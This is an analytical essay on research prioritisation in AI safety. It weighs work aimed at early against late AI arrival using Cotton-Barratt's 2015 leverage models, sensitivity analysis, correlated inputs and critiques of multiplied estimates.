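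A commenter under *Broad Timelines* disputed that the field is hedging well. He thought many people researching problems other than alignment assume long timelines, and he had seen almost no reports on how to solve those problems if timelines are short. If he is right, the field could be doing too much short-timelines work on alignment and too little on other problems, and a single figure for the whole field would not show either mistake.

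Levin comes closest to endorsing the present balance. In his essay on decision dates, first published in Multiplier, he writes that he is not sure the field is "especially far off" his leverage-weighted numbers, which put 44% of the weight before 2029. He offers no count of projects to support this.

Even a perfect match with those weights would not show that the field is balanced. Levin's multipliers are meant to reflect how neglected each period is. If they describe the value of an extra unit of work given how effort is divided today, a unit aimed at decisions before 2029 is worth 1.8 times as much as one aimed at 2029 to 2032, so the field should keep moving towards the early period. The weights are the right division only if returns in each period are logarithmic and the multipliers describe something that stays fixed when people move, such as how well researchers can foresee the problem.

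These judgements conflict less than they seem to. In 2015, "early" meant before 2035, and much of what Ord now calls long-timeline work would produce benefits before then. The field has also grown enormously since 2015, and language models have given researchers something concrete to study. The field could easily have put too little effort into preparing for early AI in 2015 and too much by 2026.

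None of the three measured how the field divides its effort between arrival dates. Delaney writes only that such an analysis could be interesting. One of his readers proposed a table with a row for each kind of project, a column for each range of arrival dates and a rough rating of leverage in each cell. Comparing the ratings with actual effort would show where leverage is high but few people are working.

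The nearest available data come from a February 2026 survey of 59 leading figures in existential risk and AI safety. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2033 there will be AI that can automate more than 90% of jobs. Respondents said which risks deserve more resources, but were not asked how to divide resources between short and long timelines. Those who expected such AI by 2032 leaned towards more work on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned towards less. The answers concern changes in spending, so they do not show how much effort already goes to each scenario.

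A proper measurement would have to record how much each project is worth if AI comes early and if it comes late. Suppose that 30% of the field's work is useful only if AI comes early, 20% only if it comes late, and 50% in either case. An analyst who counts only specialised projects will report that 30% of the field works on early AI. If the target is 80%, that looks like a serious shortage, but an analyst who counts everything that would help will report 80% and find no shortage.

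## Which inputs decide the answer

The formula for dividing the field's effort allocated 80% to early AI under logarithmic returns and 24% under square-root returns, with every other input unchanged. Some inputs affect the answer far more than others. The 2015 models are useful for identifying which, because Cotton-Barratt published each colleague's estimate for three of the inputs, and the median and range for the fourth.

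### Changing one estimate at a time

His first model, which leaves out the effect of present work on later work, favours early AI by 3.3 to 1 at the medians. That figure is the product of three ratios, so it is easy to hold two at their medians and vary the third.

The result ranges from 2.6 to 25.5 across the estimates of the probability ratio p(S)/p(L), which run from 0.17 to 1.7. It ranges from 1.1 to 6.6 across the estimates of foresight, and from 0.46 to 9.9 across those of field size. Only field size can make late work more valuable than early work, and only one of its five estimates does so. That respondent expected the late field to be 1.4 times as large as the early one. With the next lowest estimate, 5, early work is still 1.65 times as valuable as late work.

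None of the probabilities used in this model changes whether early or late work has the higher expected value, although most public arguments about timelines are about probability. The lowest ratio, 0.17, corresponds to a 15% chance that AI arrives in the early window, given that it arrives in one of the two. That chance would have to fall to about 6% for late work to match early work.

The second model, in which all future work grows out of past work, gives 0.66 at the median estimates, which favours work on late AI. The result ranges from 0.51 to 5.1 across the probability estimates and from 0.22 to 2.2 across the estimates of past work, so either input can reverse the conclusion. Work on early AI comes out ahead if the chance of early arrival is above 25%, or if past work on the late problem is more than 4.5 times past work on the early one.

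Many current forecasts put the probability of early arrival near 25%, so the exact probability matters a lot if the field grows mainly by recruiting, and much less if outside events make it grow.

### Changing several at once

Varying one input at a time is common, but it can miss many combinations of inputs. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, reviewed 280 papers, most of them highly cited, and found that 42% failed to explore these combinations properly. They picture the possible inputs as a cube. Varying one input while holding the others at the centre never reaches a corner, and with ten inputs it leaves more than 99.75% of the space unexplored.

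Multiplying the lowest values of the three inputs in Cotton-Barratt's first model gives 0.17 × 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.12, which makes late work about eight times as valuable as early work. With the highest values, the result is 1.7 × 3 × 30 = 153, so early work is 153 times as valuable as late work. Nothing in his report suggests that any respondent held either combination.

With the ratio of probabilities at its median, early work wins at every foresight estimate if the late field is ten times as large as the early one. If the late field is only five times as large, the lowest foresight estimate gives 0.22 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.55, and late work wins. Late work wins in six of the 25 combinations of the five foresight estimates and five field-size estimates. It wins in eight if the ratio of probabilities is 0.17 and in none if the ratio is 1.7.

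The model multiplies its inputs, so lowering field size from 10 to 1.4 divides the result by about seven whatever the other inputs are. Testing one input at a time therefore measures each input's effect correctly. But an input that can't reverse the verdict alone may still help reverse it in combination with others.

The answer also depends on assumptions about returns and recruiting. Suppose returns diminish with exponent η, existing work causes a share φ of the field's growth, and the field is ten times larger by the late deadline. An extra unit of work today grows by a factor of 10^φ by then, but each unit is worth 10^η times less, so early work gets a multiplier of 10^(η − φ). On the 2015 medians, early work has the higher expected value only if η − φ is above about 0.48.

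Lowering η from 1 to 0.8 cuts the result from 3.3 to 2.1. Raising φ from 0 to 40% instead cuts it to 1.3. Early work stays ahead with either change alone, but both together lower the result to 0.83, which puts late work ahead. Both values are well within the reasonable range.

### What a few colleagues' estimates can show

These ranges shouldn't be treated as confidence intervals. If the five people were a random sample from a large population, there would be a 94% chance that the population's median opinion lay between their lowest and highest answers. But Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at one institute, who had probably read the same papers and talked to each other. The median opinion of all experts could also be wrong, and a larger sample wouldn't fix that.

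The eight probability estimates were given after a discussion, which may have brought them closer together. Their minimum was 0.17 and their median 0.22, so at least four fell between those values. At least one was as high as 1.7. Half the group nearly agreed, although the range alone makes the group look evenly divided.

The medians may not describe anyone's view either. Cotton-Barratt lists the estimates without showing which ones came from the same person. Suppose the same five people estimated foresight and field size, and all accepted the median ratio of probabilities. Depending on who gave which answers, the median of their personal results could be from 1.1 to 6.6. Early work would come out ahead at the median in every case, by a margin ranging from negligible to large, but one or two of the five would still favour late work.

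If they all used the lowest ratio of probabilities instead, a majority could favour late work. Cotton-Barratt could have settled this by multiplying each person's own estimates before taking the median.

The questions were also hard to answer consistently. He notes that the early and late problems are not crisply defined, and he asked about *relevance-weighted* work, which counts research for less if it is less useful for the AI that arrives. One respondent might have given today's research full weight in the late scenario while another gave it almost none, so their answers would differ even if they expected the same number of researchers.

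### Using the average size of the late field

The calculation has to average 1/R, not R, and on the 2015 medians the difference can be large.

Suppose the early field does 1 unit of work, and the late field is equally likely to do 1 or 19. The correct multiplier is 1.9, because the average of 1/R is (1 + 1/19) ÷ 2 = 0.526, the same as if the late field were certain to do 1.9 units. Using the late field's average of 10 units would give a multiplier of 10 instead. With the other inputs at their 2015 medians, that mistake raises the value of early work relative to late work from 0.63 to 3.3, which is enough on its own to make early work look more valuable than late work.

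A late field of only 1 unit is possible but not very likely. The late field has at least as much time to work as the early one, so it would end up with the same total only if work nearly stopped after the early date or a new kind of AI made most earlier research useless.

Uncertainty about the early field has the opposite effect. If the early field is equally likely to do 0.5 or 1.5 units, its average of 1/R rises from 1 to 1.33, and the multiplier rises in proportion. The correction favours late work only to the extent that people are more uncertain about the late field than the early one, which they probably are, because it is further away.

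Cotton-Barratt's respondents may have given a typical size for the late field. If we treat their five estimates as equally likely possibilities for the late field, with the early field known, the multiplier is 4.6 instead of 10, and early work is 1.5 times as valuable as late work. The respondent who answered 1.4 accounts for about two-thirds of the average.

People can make a similar mistake when they combine final answers. Suppose one person thinks early work is ten times as valuable as late work, and another thinks it is a tenth as valuable. The average of 10 and 0.1 is about 5, which seems to favour early work. But if both had stated the value of late work relative to early work, the average would also be about 5, in favour of late work. Cotton-Barratt warns against this in a footnote to his report. The right method is to average the value of each kind of work separately and then divide.

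### When one cause changes several inputs

Multiplying averages is safe only when the inputs vary independently. The Effective Altruism Forum post *beware point estimates of problem difficulty* gives an example with two puzzles. One pays $1,000 but is almost impossible to solve in an hour, and the other pays $1 and is trivial. A coin toss decides which one you get. The average prize is about $500 and the average chance of solving the puzzle is about one half, so multiplying them suggests an hour's attempt is worth about $250. It is worth less than $1, because the large prize always comes with the almost impossible puzzle.

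AI timelines have the same structure. The difficulty of each improvement in AI affects the arrival date, the size of the field and the speed of takeoff. Forethought gives this difficulty as one of its reasons for linking late arrival to slow takeoff.

A made-up case shows how much this can matter. Let the value of an extra unit of work be its tractability divided by the size of the field. In the early scenario, tractability is 0.6 and the field size is 1, so the value is 0.6. The late scenario has two equally likely versions:

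| Why AI is late | Field size | Tractability | Value of an extra unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady but slow progress, then a slow takeoff | 20 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Progress stalls, then a sudden breakthrough and a fast takeoff | 2 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

The average value in the late scenario is 0.075, so the leverage multiplier is 8. Averaging the columns separately gives a tractability of 0.6 and a 1/R of 0.275, whose product is 0.165, so the multiplier comes out at only 3.6. If early arrival has a 20% chance, the required multiplier is 4, and this shortcut gives the wrong answer because 3.6 is below 4 while the correct multiplier is above it.

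The error can also go the other way. During a long moratorium, the safety field might grow to 20 while computing power accumulates, and that computing power might then cause a fast takeoff. If the large field is paired with the fast takeoff and the small field with the slow one, the column averages are the same as before, but the correct multiplier is 2.4.

A researcher can also easily count one cause twice. Suppose she estimates that the late field will do ten times as much work as the early one, including everything governments fund during a slow takeoff. She then doubles the multiplier to 20 because a slow takeoff gives governments more time to fund research. If she gives early arrival a 7% chance, she needs a multiplier above about 13 to favour work on early AI. The double counting therefore leads her to choose early AI when her original estimate favours late AI.

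Inputs can also change together over time, so it is risky to update an old calculation one number at a time. Ord reproduces an 80,000 Hours graph in which the average forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website, fell from about 50 years until AGI to about 5 in the space of five years, so the probability input from 2015 clearly needs replacing. Interpolating in Ord's distribution gives roughly a 35% chance of arrival by 2035, when Cotton-Barratt's early window ends. If every later date counts as late, the ratio of early to late probability is 0.54. With the other medians unchanged, the first model then gives 8.1 and the second 1.6, so both favour work on early AI.

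But past work has probably shifted towards the early problem too. If the early problem has now received twice as much work as the later one, the second model gives 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.27. Updating past work as well as the probability therefore restores the model's original result, which updating the probability alone would reverse.

### Objections to multiplying rough guesses

The charity evaluator GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014) criticises similar calculations in other fields, arguing that one missing or poorly estimated number can make the result of a long chain of estimates badly wrong. Its example is the economist Robin Hanson's list of ten conditions for signing up to have one's body frozen after death, each of which he gives a probability of 50% to 80%. If one of them really had a probability of 1 in 100,000, the calculation would be useless.

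A ratio is somewhat safer than a chain of this kind, because anything that affects both scenarios equally cancels out. But Cotton-Barratt's formula leaves out some factors that differ between the scenarios. One is the value of success, which Forethought estimates is 1.29 or 1.54 times as high in 2035 as in 2027. Including it lowers the first model's result from 3.3 to 2.6 or 2.1. Replacing logarithmic returns with the odds model can reverse the result if the early field has less than about an 8% chance of success.

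Ordinary errors also accumulate. Suppose each of the three ratios has a two in three chance of being within a factor of three of the truth, and that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The product then has a two in three chance of being within a factor of 6.7. If the result is 3.3, there is still a 27% chance that late work is more valuable. Three more equally uncertain ratios would widen the factor to 15 and raise that chance to 33%. A more detailed model can therefore be less reliable, unless its extra inputs are fairly well known.

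Security analysts have argued more fiercely about a formula that multiplies the threat of a terrorist attack by the target's vulnerability and the consequences. In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) objects that the formula ignores correlations between the three terms and that the numbers are subjective and ambiguous. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) add that ignoring these correlations can reverse the ranking of risks. They would replace the formula with models of how attackers respond to defences.

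The correlation problem applies directly to AI timelines, as the two versions of late arrival show. The problem of an intelligent opponent is less relevant, although donors and researchers respond to each other's choices. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) was less critical of the general approach. It called threat, vulnerability and consequences a "philosophically suitable framework" for breaking down risk, but it wrote risk as a function of the three, not necessarily their product. The AI calculation can likewise keep its terms and estimate them together for each possible future.

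GiveWell prefers to make final decisions by comparing several lines of argument and limiting the weight of any that are very uncertain, however large the numbers they produce. By that standard, a calculation in which early work comes out 153 times as valuable should get no more weight than an equally uncertain one in which it comes out three times as valuable. A researcher following this approach would also consider which project suits her skills, how similar projects have turned out and what well-informed people advise.

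GiveWell still defends explicit calculations as a way to find out what people disagree about. It thinks its own cost-effectiveness estimates have probably helped more by making its staff clarify and debate their views than by ranking charities. Suppose two researchers disagree about whether to focus on early AI. One puts the ratios of probability, foresight and field size at 0.2, 1.5 and 20, which multiply to 6. The other puts them at 0.25, 1 and 2, which multiply to 0.5. The second researcher favours late AI despite thinking early arrival more likely than the first does. More debate about when AI will arrive wouldn't resolve this, because they mainly disagree about how much the field will grow.

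That at least gives them something to investigate. Cotton-Barratt thought people might easily narrow the range of estimates by sharing their reasons, since few had thought about these inputs before. GiveWell is less hopeful, and warns that the numbers that most affect a calculation are often the hardest to learn about. Researchers can count the field's present staff, but would find it much harder to learn how much of its future growth today's work will cause.

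### The inputs compared

The table starts from the 2015 medians and changes one input at a time. A result above 1 favours early AI. The ranges for AI research and the chance of success are illustrative, and the row for the chance of success uses the odds model with b = 1.

| Input | A higher value favours | Range | Early work's value relative to late work | Can it reverse the verdict alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
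| **First model (3.3 at the medians)** | | | | |
| Ratio of probabilities, early to late | Early | 0.17 to 1.7 | 2.6 to 25.5 | No |
| Foresight, early relative to late | Early | 0.5 to 3 | 1.1 to 6.6 | No |
| Field size, late relative to early | Early | 1.4 to 30 | 0.46 to 9.9 | Yes, below 3.0 |
| Uncertainty about the late field's size | Late | Exactly 10, or equally likely 1 or 19 | 3.3 to 0.63 | Yes |
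| How fast returns diminish (η) | Early | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1.04 to 10 | Only below 0.48 |
| Share of growth caused by existing work (φ) | Late | 0% to 100% | 3.3 to 0.33 | Yes, above 52% |
| AI research in both scenarios, relative to human work before the early deadline | Late | 0 to 20 | 3.3 to 0.47 | Yes, above 3.4 |
| Early field's chance of success | Early | 1% to 50% | 0.4 to 10 | Yes, below about 8% |
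| Value of success, late relative to early | Late | 1.29 to 1.54 | 2.6 to 2.1 | No |
| **Second model (0.66 at the medians)** | | | | |
| Ratio of probabilities, early to late | Early | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.51 to 5.1 | Yes, above 0.33 |
| Past work, late relative to early | Early | 1 to 10 | 0.22 to 2.2 | Yes, above 4.5 |
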